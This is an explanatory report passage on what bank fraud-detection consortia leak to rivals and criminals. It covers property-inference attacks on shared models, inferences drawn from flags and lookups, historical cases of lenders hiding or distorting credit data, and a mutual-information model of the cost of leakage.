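1. Bank A saves the shared model at the start and end of each round. It subtracts its own contribution from the change, which leaves Bank C's update.
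2. It divides some of its own records into batches that include payments by cryptocurrency exchanges and batches that do not.
3. Starting from the saved model, it trains on each batch and keeps the resulting update, labelled "with" or "without".
4. After enough rounds, it trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. Melis and colleagues mostly used a random forest of 50 trees.
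5. It gives Bank C's real updates to the classifier, which returns a probability for each. The average over many rounds is the answer for Bank C's whole dataset.

Building the classifier took less than a minute on average, on an ordinary workstation. Bank A does nothing unusual in the consortium itself.

Melis and colleagues measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to one without it. AUC is a different measure from AUPRC, and guessing scores 0.5. In tests with two members and a model that sorted photographs by traits such as gender or smiling, the classifier detected the race of the people pictured, or whether they wore glasses, with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.0. These properties had almost no correlation with what the model was learning, but the early layers of a network separate inputs by many features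 that the task doesn't need.

Another test resembles a bank entering a new segment. The researchers included photographs with a certain property in the target's data only between steps 500 and 1,500 of training, and the classifier's output visibly rose and fell with them. A rival that saw such a jump could compare its date with public events, such as an advertising campaign.

These tests favored the attacker in some ways. The batches were small, often 32 photographs, and in the main tests half of the target's batches contained only examples with the property. Naseri and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a working consortium, with 5 to 30 members who each made ten passes through their data per round. With ten members, the attack was right 87% of the time, and record-level noise did little to stop it. But only the attacker and the target had any data with the property, while in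 banking several members would usually serve the same kinds of customer.

More members make the attack harder. Melis and colleagues found that on images it weakened with more than about a dozen members, although with 30 they could still identify many of the people who wrote reviews. A consortium of five or six banks, like the schemes in Singapore, has far fewer members. In a group that small, Bank A might learn that another member had begun to serve cryptocurrency exchanges but not which member, though the coordinator would normally know. Removing the senders' names may not help much. According to *IntraShuffler* (2026), updates from the same member keep a recognisable pattern from round to round, because its data shifts the model in a characteristic direction.

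### What the finished model reveals

A bank can run a similar attack without seeing any model updates. In the anti-money-laundering example in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020), one bank wants to know whether most of another bank's customers are women, or how many earn above a certain amount, so that it can plan a marketing campaign. It can only send records to the joint model and read its outputs. Encryption during training doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack starts after training ends.

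The attacker trains 100 imitation models on its own data plus invented data for the other bank, half of it with the property and half without. It runs the same records, at most 1,000, through each imitation model and trains a classifier on the outputs. Then it runs those records through the real model.

In one set of experiments, the attacker had to decide whether a group made up a third or two-thirds of the honest party's data. Across medical, census, crime, review and shopping data, it was right 59% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was most accurate when inferring the share of people with high incomes in census data. Removing the income column before training only lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%, because age, occupation and other columns carry much of the same information. In return, the honest party's own model improved by 0.58% to 5.9%.

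How much leaked depended on the type of model and on the property. When the researchers added an artificial attribute to the census data, the attack was right 84.5% of the time on average against logistic regression, essentially the simple model above, and 71.3% against a neural network. A bank that prefers simple models because it can explain them to a regulator may therefore reveal more. The attack nearly always worked well when the artificial attribute helped to predict the outcome, and usually did little better than guessing when the attribute didn't help. A fraud model would reveal most about customer traits that correlate with fraud, which are probably the traits a competitor most wants to know.

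Finding an exact share was harder. The attacker had to choose between 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and correctly identified the share of one gender between 44% and 59% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Those options are 20 points apart, whereas rates of illicit payments are usually below 1%, so the experiments don't show whether a rival could tell 0.3% from 0.4%.

A bank that joins late is more exposed than the founders. An existing member can compare the model before and after the newcomer's arrival and attribute the change to the newcomer. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with three parties, the attacker correctly identified the majority gender in the newcomer's data between 63% and 87% of the time.

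### Which secrets are at risk, and from whom

| Business secret | Attack | Access needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual payments | Reconstruction with a doctored model | Coordinator that tampers and sees each update | Strong in the laboratory: all of 2,048 records, or 25–84% of 1,024 after several training steps |
| Individual payments | Reconstruction by matching gradients | Coordinator that follows the rules | Weak for modern image models; little tested on tables of data |
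| Whether a bank holds a known record | Membership inference | Coordinator or any member | Moderate: 65–82% on shopping records with four members |
| Which bank serves a customer | Source inference | Coordinator with some data on that customer | Moderate: up to 88% on average with ten members, none of them banks |
| Fraud rate | Label-distribution inference | Coordinator that sees last-layer gradients | Exact for a simple model and one training step; uncertain for rates below 1% |
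| Entry into a new segment | Property inference in each round | Other member if there are two; otherwise mainly the coordinator | Strong for two members sharing photographs; weaker with more than about a dozen |
| Customer mix | Property inference from the finished model | Any member that can query the model | Moderate: 59–98% with two parties and large differences |
| Customer mix of a new member | Comparing models before and after it joins | Any existing member | Limited: 63–87% for one census attribute with three parties |

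All of these results come from laboratories, and there is no publicly known case of anyone using such an attack against a real consortium. This is only mildly reassuring, because a member that runs property inference on models it was entitled to receive leaves no trace for the others to find.

The fear of an attack has nevertheless affected at least one project, a Swedish pilot described by Valadi and colleagues in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information and that one participant could perhaps reconstruct another's private data, though not easily. The pilot ended without an extension. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks of each project.

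## What flags reveal, and what lenders' behaviour shows about the cost

Extracting a bank's private information from a model update takes some skill, but a flag openly links its sender to a suspicious customer. If Bank C warns the other banks about the company that wired the €60,000 abroad, they also learn that what Bank C noticed met its threshold for sending a flag.

A more useful flag usually reveals more. IT Finanzmagazin's *Föderierter Signalaustausch* (2026), an article by an engineer at a technology vendor, proposes that each signal should carry the type of fraud, the reliability of the warning, its source, the time and an expiry date. The recipient needs these details to decide what to do. But the type of fraud hints at what Bank C's system can detect, and the time hints at how fast it works. If Bank B sends money to Bank C at 14:05 and gets the flag at 14:50, Bank C took at most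 45 minutes to flag the payment.

In this design, members use a secret key to turn phone numbers, card numbers and other identifiers into codes, and a central hub looks for matches. A bank can recognise the company from its code if it also has the company's phone number, but not if it has never dealt with the company. A bank that has the number is also more likely to be competing for the company's business. If every member holds the same key, one of them could also compute the codes for all possible phone numbers and look up any code it sees.

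### What a rival can work out from lookups and flags

A bank also gives something away when it asks a question. If Bank C asks the other members about a company, the company is probably its customer or has applied to become one. Bayes' rule gives the probability. Suppose 10% of local companies are customers or applicants of Bank C. In a year, Bank C asks about 5% of these companies and about 0.1% of all the others, perhaps because they paid one of its customers. Once Bank A has seen a lookup, the probability that the company is a customer or applicant is:

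$$P(\text{customer}\mid\text{lookup})=\frac{0.05\times 0.10}{0.05\times 0.10+0.001\times 0.90}\approx 0.85$$

One question has raised the probability from 10% to 85%, and Bank A's sales staff could call the company the same afternoon.

When someone applied for a mortgage in the United States and the lender checked their credit record, the credit bureaus sold the news to competing lenders as a "trigger lead". They could sell a single lead dozens or even hundreds of times, according to Law360's *How Prohibiting Trigger Leads May Affect Mortgage Marketing* (2025). Since March 2026, a federal law has limited these leads to lenders that have the borrower's consent or an existing relationship with the borrower, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Trigger Lead Restrictions Begin As Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Takes Effect* (2026).

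A series of flags can expose the detection rule. Suppose Bank A wants to know whether Bank C flags customers above a risk score of 60 or only above 80, and initially considers the two thresholds equally likely. Bank A can't see Bank C's scores, but it can run its own model on the flagged customers they share. The two models agree only roughly, so Bank A expects 40% of these customers to score below 75 on its own model if Bank C's threshold is 60, and 10% if it is 80. Each flagged customer who scores below 75 multiplies the odds that the threshold is 60 by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Each who scores 75 or above multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds.

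| Flags seen | Of these, below 75 | Odds that the threshold is 60 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 4.7 to 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 4 | 22.5 to 1 | 96% |

Ten flags are enough here because Bank A is choosing between only two thresholds. It would need many more to find the exact figure, and Bank C may change its threshold in the meantime.

The number of flags is also informative. If Bank C has published that it has 100,000 business customers and it sends 400 flags in a year, its rivals know that it flags 0.4% of them. If the number doubles after Bank C starts advertising ten-minute account opening, they can guess that the faster process caused the increase.

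### What a freeze teaches a criminal

Criminals can learn from freezes, like the launderer that Ni and colleagues simulated. In the model behind that simulation, launderers choose their next payments to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{laundered value}]-P(\text{detected}\mid\text{past freezes})\times C$$

where C is what detection costs them in frozen accounts and seized assets. Each freeze changes their estimate of the probability, and besides splitting or delaying payments they can switch to other routes and accounts.

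If a bank flagged every transaction above a fixed amount, a gang could find that limit quickly. Suppose the gang knows that €2,000 gets through and €18,000 doesn't. It tries €10,000, then keeps testing the midpoint of the range that must contain the limit. After four tests it knows the limit to within €1,000 and has had, on average, two accounts frozen. Real detectors combine many features, so the gang would need more tests and would learn less from each.

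Sharing flags gives the gang another clue. Suppose the gang also has an account at Bank A that has only received a salary. If Bank A freezes it the day after Bank C's flag, the gang can infer that another bank sent a warning, and it will abandon accounts that Bank C was still watching. Bank C therefore depends on the discretion of everyone who receives its flags. Ni and colleagues point out that freezing an account also removes it from the payment network, so the banks learn nothing more from it.

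### Why a lender hides its good customers

There is little public evidence on how much business banks lose by sending flags. But lenders have exchanged customer records through credit bureaus and public registers for decades, and economists have studied how lenders behave when rivals can read those records.

Suppose 100 companies each want to borrow €100,000 for a year, and 90 will repay while 10 will repay nothing. An outside bank can't tell which are which. Leaving aside its other costs, it must charge about 11% interest so that the 90 cover the €1 million lost on the 10. Bank C has dealt with these companies for years and can tell them apart. It can charge a good company 10% without losing its business, because the outside bank can't profitably offer less. Most of the €10,000 interest on that loan is profit that Bank C earns only because its rivals lack its information.

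The outside bank's position is even worse than this, because if it offers everyone 11%, Bank C will keep the good companies by charging slightly less and let the bad ones go. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) traces this argument to papers that Sharpe and Rajan published in the early 1990s. If the lenders shared their records, a rival could offer the good companies 2%, and Bank C would have to match the offer or lose them.

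Bank C can benefit from sharing too. When it lends in a new city as an outsider, other lenders' records could help it avoid borrowers who will default. Sharing may also improve repayment. Pagano and Padilla argue that borrowers have more reason to repay if they know lenders report defaults to each other, since one default will harm their standing with every lender. They add that sharing more detail can weaken this effect, because a borrower with an otherwise excellent record may have less to fear from a single default if lenders can see the whole record.

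Sharing information seems to have real benefits. Jappelli and Pagano's *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* found more bank lending and lower indicators of default in countries where lenders shared information, whether through private bureaus or public registers. But countries differ in many other ways, and a national average is weak evidence of whether a particular lender gains.

### Argentina: distorting the ratings

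Argentina's central bank has run a register of business borrowers since 1991. Every lender must rate its borrowers from 1 (best) to 5. Ratings of 3 or worse mostly follow from missed payments, but the choice between 1 and 2 is up to the lender. These ratings helped predict default. In the sample that Giannetti and colleagues studied, 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 defaulted within six months, compared with 21% of those rated 2.

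Until 1998, other lenders could see the ratings only of borrowers who were in default or owed more than $200,000 in total, because distributing the rest on magnetic tape would have cost too much. CD-ROMs solved that problem. In April 1998 the central bank announced that lenders would also see the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers, and the change took effect in July.

For three months, lenders knew that rivals would see their ratings but could not yet see their rivals' ratings. Any changes they made to their ratings in that time could not have been a response to what rivals' ratings showed. Giannetti and colleagues compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000, whose ratings were about to become visible, with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000, whose ratings were already visible.

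| | Good borrowers with one lender | Weaker borrowers with several lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating | Down from 1 to 2 | Up from 2 to 1 |
| Extra likelihood before disclosure | About 3 percentage points | 8.9 percentage points |
| Usual likelihood before the announcement | 1.1% | 16% |
| Which banks did it | Local banks | All kinds |
| Likely motive | Keep rivals away | Keep other lenders from pulling out |

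The downgrades closely match what the poaching theory predicts. They came entirely from local banks, which tend to have the most private information about their customers. They were less common for larger companies, which are easier for outsiders to assess, and in states with fewer branches competing for each borrower. The extra downgrades stopped after July. They also seem to have worked, since the downgraded borrowers found new lenders less often than other good borrowers and became more dependent on local banks.

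For weaker borrowers, lenders had the opposite motive. If one bank reveals its doubts about a company, the others may call in their loans, and the company may collapse before it repays the first bank. Lenders upgraded weaker borrowers that had several lenders, but not those that had only one.

The sample is small, and the simplest comparison of downgrades is significant only at the 10% level. Argentina was also heading into a recession, but that would not explain why banks downgraded good borrowers and upgraded weak ones at the same time, or why they did so only for companies whose ratings were about to become visible. Downgrades from 1 to 3 or worse, which would have forced the bank to set aside more capital, did not increase. Banks distorted the ratings where doing so cost them nothing and the central bank would have had trouble proving it.

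The effect was also limited. Lenders left most ratings unchanged, and the register still helped good borrowers who had a single lender get more of their credit from foreign banks.

### PayNet: deciding when to join

Argentine banks had to report, whereas American lenders could choose whether to join PayNet, a credit bureau for loans and leases on equipment such as trucks and copiers. Before PayNet opened in 2001, lenders often didn't know whether an applicant had repaid a similar loan elsewhere. PayNet required every member to hand over its past, present and future records, and only members could buy reports.

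The rule on past records let Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021) see how lenders had behaved before they joined. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* follows 218 lenders that joined by 2014, using the files of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers. It divides the country into markets by region and equipment type, and measures how often borrowers in each market changed lenders. If borrowers seldom switch, their current lenders probably know a lot that outsiders don't. In the median market, only 3% of borrowers left a lender in any quarter.

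Lenders waited 5.2 years on average before joining the bureau. Those in markets where borrowers switched often had fewer captive customers to lose, and they joined sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the switching rate brought the date forward by about a year and a half. In markets that a lender might enter, an increase of the same size delayed joining by 1.6 years, because the lender could win customers there without the bureau's help and so had less to gain from joining. Small lenders and those that specialised in a few types of equipment also joined later.

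Lenders that stayed out of the bureau lost more as it grew. Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the chance that the borrower would leave a non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, nearly 25% of the usual rate. When membership in its markets doubled, a non-member lost about an eighth of its market share. The late-payment rate among its borrowers also rose by half a percentage point, which suggests that the better borrowers were the ones leaving.

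Liberti and colleagues could study only lenders that eventually joined, so their results can't show how many never did. Those that never joined may have had the strongest reasons to keep their data private.

PayNet's rules also dealt with several of the leaks that affect flags. Its reports did not name the lender behind each loan, and lenders could not see each other's lookups. Members had to buy files one at a time and could not search by industry or location to build a list of prospects. PayNet took the records directly from lenders' computer systems and checked them against public filings, which made the kind of distortion seen in Argentina difficult. A consortium would struggle to check flags this way, because an auditor can confirm a missed payment, but a risk score is a judgement and it may take months to find out whether it was right.

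### The data that card companies stopped sharing

Lenders don't treat all customer data alike. In 2013, American credit bureaus launched a product that combined credit card balances with the amounts cardholders paid each month. Rival lenders could use it to tell which cardholders spent heavily and paid in full, earning the lender fees from shops, and which carried debt and paid interest. They could buy lists of the most profitable people and send them offers.

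The large card companies responded by withholding the payment amounts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote to six of them asking why, and summarised their answers in *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*. The share of card accounts with payment amounts fell from 88% in late 2013 to 40% by 2015. One large company stopped sharing the amounts first and others soon followed, some saying they didn't want to be at a disadvantage. The answers suggested that the companies wanted to make it harder for rivals to offer better terms to their more profitable and less risky customers.

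Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025), in *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, found that customers of the lenders that stopped sharing spent 31% more on average than customers of those that continued. The competitive threat was real, since people whose payment data the new product exposed the most opened relatively more new cards right after it appeared. Over the same years, lenders shared more of this information for mortgages, car loans and unsecured loans. The researchers found that the information did little to predict profit for car loans and unsecured loans.

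PayNet grew while this arrangement collapsed, and the rules on access may be part of the reason. A lender that withheld records from PayNet couldn't read anyone else's. American consumer bureaus have no such rule, so a card company could withhold its own customers' payments and still buy information about everyone else's.

### Is a fraud flag like a credit record?

The poaching argument applies to customers whom rivals want. Banks do not want money launderers, so a bank that names one gives its competitors no customer worth poaching. The bank may also benefit from sharing the name, because a criminal it expels will probably open an account at another bank and use it to receive money stolen from the first bank's customers. On this view, fraud data is not a competitive asset, and banks can share lists of criminals while still competing on prices and service. PYMNTS's *Shared Signals Are Helping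 Banks Stop Fraud Sooner* calls such threats "pre-competitive".

What firms do offers some support for this view. In the UK, banks, insurers and telephone companies share fraud data through Cifas, a non-profit organisation founded in 1988, according to S&P Global (2025). In November 2026, Dobler (2026), in *Banken und Sparkassen gründen gemeinsames Unternehmen gegen Betrug*, reported that Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and the German savings banks' association were founding a joint company to fight fraud. And the American card companies that hid what their good customers paid went on reporting who was behind on their debts. (This last example is weaker than it looks, because under the regulations and industry terms, a lender that reports an account at all has to say whether it is overdue.)

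The PayNet results suggest that staying out of a consortium could also be costly. If members get better at blocking criminals, the criminals will presumably move to banks outside it, just as lenders outside PayNet ended up with more late payers.

Slow progress on sharing doesn't prove that banks fear competition, because it could have other causes. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) attributes it to inconsistent definitions, which make it hard to combine different banks' reports. But American Banker's *Banks need to begin sharing information about sophisticated fraud*, an opinion piece, lists both complex regulation and concerns about competitive advantage as reasons why banks rarely exchange useful intelligence. Neither article measures how much each obstacle matters.

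The argument that fraud data is non-competitive is convincing for confirmed criminals, but most flags go out before anyone has confirmed fraud, and many are wrong. In the synthetic American payments described earlier, 30% of the alerts were right with ordinary training and only 6% with focal loss. At either rate, if a bank sent all its alerts to its rivals, most of the names would belong to honest customers.

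A false flag may be an even better sales lead than a mortgage lookup. Suppose Bank C flags a builder and holds up its payroll. Bank A also handles some of the builder's payments and can see that nothing is wrong. It now knows that Bank C is inconveniencing a good customer, and it can offer the builder an account without delays. This would be a misuse of the flag, but Bank C would have trouble proving it.

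The risk therefore depends on when a bank sends its warning. A bank sends a COSMIC Alert after it has decided to end the relationship, so it is no longer trying to keep the customer. It sends a Request much earlier, when it may still want to keep the customer. But the early messages are also the ones that could stop money before it leaves.

Argentina's upgrades point to a problem even when the suspicion is correct. If Bank C has lent €200,000 to the importer, a flag could lead other banks to close the importer's accounts, and Bank C might never recover the loan. Bank C then has a reason to wait, or to understate the risk, until the importer has repaid. The other banks may also react strongly. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied the same Argentine reform in *Public Information and Coordination* and found that lenders responded more to information that everyone could see than to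 what they knew privately, because it helped them predict what the other lenders would do. A bank might keep a customer despite its own doubts, but close the account once it knows that five others have read the same flag. A shared mistake could therefore do an honest importer more damage than the same mistake made at each bank separately.

The poaching motive is strongest if members share a risk score for every customer. A low score then works like a rating of 1 in Argentina, and a rival can pick out companies that Bank C has examined and found safe. A consortium can avoid this by sending only scores above a threshold, but then Bank A could not use low scores to clear a payment that its own system had wrongly stopped.

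## How leakage is counted as a cost

Lenders have hidden and distorted information to protect their business, but a bank deciding whether to join a consortium has to weigh the damage from leakage against the gain in detection. Ni and colleagues put both into one formula, in which the leakage cost is the amount of information leaked multiplied by a price. The price is much harder to find than the amount, which has an exact definition.

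### The payoff from taking part

For bank i, the payoff is

$$u_i = \mathbb{E}[\text{detection quality}] - \beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[\text{compliance costs}] - \kappa_i\, I(\theta_i;\,G_i)$$

𝔼 means expected value. Detection quality is what the bank gains when the shared model catches more crime, including a safer financial system and lower regulatory penalties. Compliance costs are the costs of investigating payments and freezing accounts, and β is the weight the bank gives them. Ni and colleagues assume that the consortium's combined risk scores trigger investigations, so a bank's report has little effect on its own workload if there are many members.

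The last term is the leakage cost. G is the bank's records for the period (its accounts and the payments between them), and θ is the set of model parameters the bank reports. I(θ; G) is the mutual information between θ and G, and κ (kappa) is the bank's loss per unit of mutual information.

The formula has no term for the profit a bank loses when its rivals get a better model. Ni and colleagues introduce customer friction separately, when they model competition for depositors.

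### Leakage from a single number

Mutual information measures how much a report reduces the reader's uncertainty on average. Suppose a rival thinks that Bank C's alert threshold is equally likely to be any of eight values. It would need three yes-or-no questions to find the right one. If a report narrows the choice to two values, the rival needs only one more question, so the report has leaked two bits. In general, for a secret X and a report Y,

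$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y\mid X)}{p(Y)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how likely the report is, given the true secret, with how likely it is overall. If the report does not depend on the secret, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0.

Now suppose Bank C reports its fraud rate with some random noise added. Its rivals expect a rate of about 0.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The signal's spread is three times the noise's, so the signal-to-noise ratio (snr), which compares their squares, is 9. The leakage is

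$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\text{snr}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10 \approx 1.66 \text{ bits}$$

*Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, by Guo, Shamai and Verdú, connects this formula to the error in the rival's best guess. The report reduces the variance of that error to 1/(1 + snr), or one-tenth, of its original value, so its standard deviation falls from 0.15 points to 0.047.

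In this example, each extra bit halves the rival's typical error. The first bit cuts it from 0.15 points to 0.075, and the fifth from about 0.009 to 0.005. The payoff formula deducts the same amount from Bank C's payoff for both bits, although the fifth would hardly matter to a rival.

### How much noise a bank would choose

To turn bits into money, suppose that κ is €200,000 per bit. Suppose also that a perfectly accurate report would be worth €1 million to Bank C through better detection, and that a noisy report is worth the fraction of this equal to snr/(1 + snr), the share of the uncertainty that it removes. Leaving compliance costs aside, Bank C's net payoff is

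$$V\,\frac{\text{snr}}{1+\text{snr}} - \frac{\kappa}{2}\log_2(1+\text{snr})$$

where V is the €1 million.

| Noise (percentage points) | Leakage (bits) | Detection benefit | Leakage cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 0.50 | €500,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| 0.100 | 0.85 | €692,000 | €170,000 | €522,000 |
| 0.062 | 1.40 | €856,000 | €279,000 | €576,000 |
| 0.050 | 1.66 | €900,000 | €332,000 | €568,000 |
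| 0.025 | 2.60 | €973,000 | €521,000 | €452,000 |
| 0.010 | 3.91 | €996,000 | €782,000 | €214,000 |

The net payoff peaks where a slightly more accurate report would add as much to the leakage cost as to the detection benefit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1+\text{snr} = 2\ln 2\,\frac{V}{\kappa} \approx 1.39\,\frac{V}{\kappa}$$

The best noise level is therefore about 0.062 points. It would rise to 0.096 points if κ were €400,000, and if κ were above €1.39 million, Bank C would do best to send only noise.

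This level is best for Bank C alone, but the other members have to use its noisy report. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that pool data to estimate a statistic, where each member decides whether to join and how much noise to add. Members protected themselves so heavily that large groups either didn't form or produced poor estimates. When a central designer set one noise level for everyone and members chose only whether to join, the results came within a constant factor of the best possible. These members had privacy costs but did not compete with each other. Still, the finding suggests that a consortium should fix the noise level in its rules.

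The example leaves out that a report's usefulness for detection depends on what it contains as well as how much it reveals. Losavio and colleagues built test cases in which the suspicious sign was the total number of payments into an account. Sharing payment counts raised AUPRC by 0.033, while sharing a much richer summary of the account raised it by 0.043. In other cases, the evidence lay in one particular hidden account, such as the one that closed a loop of payments, and the counts added only 0.002, compared with 0.047 for the richer summary. A bank that wants to limit leakage therefore has to know which laundering patterns it is trying to catch.

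### Deciding whether to join

A bank that stays out still has its own detector, so it should join only if the consortium improves on that by more than the added costs. In Ni and colleagues' notation, the gain from joining is

$$\Delta U_i = B_i(S) - B_i(\{i\}) - c_i\,\Delta n_i - \kappa_i I_i$$

S is the set of members. B(S) is bank i's detection benefit as one of them, and B({i}) is its benefit from working alone. Δn is the number of extra investigations and c is the cost of each one. The bank joins if the result is zero or more. (The full version adds a reward for accurate reports, which is left out here.)

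Because B depends on who else has joined, one bank's exit can make others leave. Suppose Banks D and E join the three banks from the earlier examples. The five banks have different costs, but each member gains €100,000 a year in detection if all five take part, €90,000 if four do, €70,000 if three do and €40,000 if two do.

| Bank | Added compliance cost | Leakage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
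| A | €40,000 | €70,000 | €110,000 |
| B | €45,000 | €50,000 | €95,000 |
| C | €20,000 | €60,000 | €80,000 |
| D | €30,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| E | €15,000 | €15,000 | €30,000 |

With all five banks in the consortium, only Bank A loses money, and it leaves. Each remaining bank's gain then falls to €90,000, which is less than Bank B's costs, so Bank B leaves too. The gain falls to €70,000 and Bank C leaves, then to €40,000 and Bank D leaves, and Bank E has no one to share with. Bank A's €10,000 shortfall is enough to collapse the consortium, even though the five banks together would have gained €500,000 a year at a cost of €365,000.

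If the consortium could cut Bank A's leakage cost by €15,000, all five banks would stay. They would then form a minimum viable coalition, which is a group where every member does at least as well as it would alone and no smaller group within it meets that condition. Because at least one bank in any smaller group would do better alone, the consortium can't start with two banks and grow. If each bank waits for the others to join, the consortium may never start.

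Ni and colleagues compare this unravelling to adverse selection in insurance, where the healthiest customers leave first and make the pool worse for those who stay. They expect banks with a lot of cross-border business and low compliance costs to join early, and large banks with good data to be harder to keep.

The cascade depends on the assumption that every extra member helps all the others. In Ni and colleagues' own simulations, the consortium's AUPRC rose when they removed either Spain or the United States. If a member like that leaves, the others may have more reason to stay.

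### Where the values of kappa come from

Ni and colleagues calibrated κ for the seven markets in their synthetic data using the method of moments, which finds parameter values that make a model reproduce chosen statistics. They got 0.089 for the United States, 0.105 for China, and between 0.045 and 0.073 for the other markets. They suggest that China's figure is the highest because competition causes more friction there. But the gap between China and the United States is only 0.016, and its standard error is about 0.019 if the two estimates are independent, so the data don't clearly show that κ differs between the two countries.

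These values are not in any currency, so they don't show what a bit costs a bank. It is also doubtful that they measure leakage. The calibration fitted 17 parameters to 49 statistics, including detection rates, error rates, cross-border payment volumes and the damage done by launderers who adapt. None of the kinds of statistic that Ni and colleagues list measures leakage, and they don't report the mutual information. κ appears in the payoff only multiplied by the mutual information, so doubling the leakage and halving κ would leave every bank's payoff unchanged. A standard test found no significant conflict between the model and the 49 statistics (p = 0.20), but the test can't confirm a quantity that those statistics don't cover.

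The calibrated values also seem to conflict with the theory. In the model, truthful reporting is worthwhile only if a measure of the long-run value of detection, multiplied by the share of payments that are illicit, exceeds the compliance and leakage costs. With the calibrated values, this product is about 0.008, but the compliance cost alone is at least 0.068 in every market. Perhaps the terms are in different units, but Ni and colleagues don't explain how to convert them.

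Researchers can still use synthetic payments for the rest of the formula. They can attack simulated banks' updates to see how much information the updates reveal, and add noise to see how much detection suffers. But simulated customers do not switch banks because a rival has read an update, so the data contain no lost profit from which to estimate κ. Ni and colleagues justify the leakage term partly with a study by Doerr and co-authors, who found that California's privacy law changed the competition between banks and financial technology firms in mortgage lending. This suggests that disclosure rules can affect competition, but it does not give a price per bit of leaked information.

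Liberti and colleagues provide the closest real evidence. They measured a rise in borrower departures after another lender shared the borrower's file through PayNet. A bank could combine a figure like that with its profit per customer to get a cost per loan file, but there is no obvious way to convert this into a cost per bit of a model update.

### Bits are not worth the same to a rival

One bit could reveal to Bank A whether Bank C has started to serve cryptocurrency exchanges, while another could reveal whether Bank C processed an odd number of payments last month. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand in both cases, both bits add the same amount to the mutual information, and the formula assigns Bank C the same cost for each.

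Even for a single secret, the number of bits leaked can be misleading. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example by Smith that compares two ways of leaking a secret number. For an 80-bit number, one system reveals the whole number one time in eight, and otherwise reveals only that the number is being withheld. The other always reveals only the first 11 bits. The first system leaks about 10.2 bits on average and the second leaks 11, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker can guess the whole number at least one time in eight with the first system, and has practically no chance with the second.

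Mutual information measures average leakage, so a bank whose updates are usually harmless but occasionally expose a major client would look safe by this measure. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that a worst-case guarantee is stronger because it also covers unlikely events.

### Who learns the secret

The formula uses the mutual information between the bank's records and its own update, whoever gets to read that update. A bank on another continent and a competitor across the street count the same. A more realistic version would add up the cost over all the readers:

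$$\text{leakage cost}_i = \sum_j \kappa_{ij}\, I(V_j;\,G_i)$$

Here V is what reader j sees, and κ now depends on how much reader j's knowledge would hurt bank i. Other work already includes parts of this. *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (2024) makes a user's privacy cost depend on how many third parties buy the data. *ERIS* (2026), which describes a federated learning method, measures leakage by the part of an update the attacker can see.

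Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, studied a coordinator that sees only the sum of the members' updates. The other members' updates act as noise, so the leakage about any one member falls as more join. If all the updates are Gaussian with the same spread, the sum leaks ½ log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits about each parameter in one member's update, where N is the number of members. This is 0.5 bits with two members, 0.16 with five and 0.04 with twenty. In a test on images, the leakage about one of 20 members fell below 5% of the information in a batch of its data. The proof assumes that all members draw their data from the same distribution, which is not true of banks with different customers.

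A bank can also lose secrets without joining the consortium. Banks A and B have records of payments to and from Bank C, so the data they share may reveal something about Bank C. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when one user of an online platform shares data that reveals information about others, they have less reason to protect their own. In Ni and colleagues' model, a bank that stays out leaks nothing, so the whole leakage term counts as a cost of joining. If the data Banks A and B share already reveals some of Bank C's secrets, only the extra leakage from joining should count, and joining looks more attractive.

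### Scaling the scores hides nothing

Suppose Bank C multiplies all its risk scores by 0.8 before sending them. Anyone who knows the rule can divide by 0.8 and recover the originals, so the mutual information stays the same. This is true of any invertible transformation, meaning one that can be undone.

In their main experiment, Ni and colleagues represent underreporting by scaling the parameters by 0.8. This scaling doesn't reduce leakage by their own measure, so the leakage term can't explain why a bank would underreport this way, even though they argue that banks underreport partly to reduce leakage. A bank might still do it to avoid investigations or to keep customers.

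Noise reduces leakage. Ni and colleagues' appendix includes a smaller model in which each bank replaces part of its signal with random noise. If Bank C sent 80% signal and 20% noise, and the signal and noise had the same spread before mixing, the report would leak about two bits. A secret scaling factor that changed at random every day would also work as noise, because the reader could not undo it.

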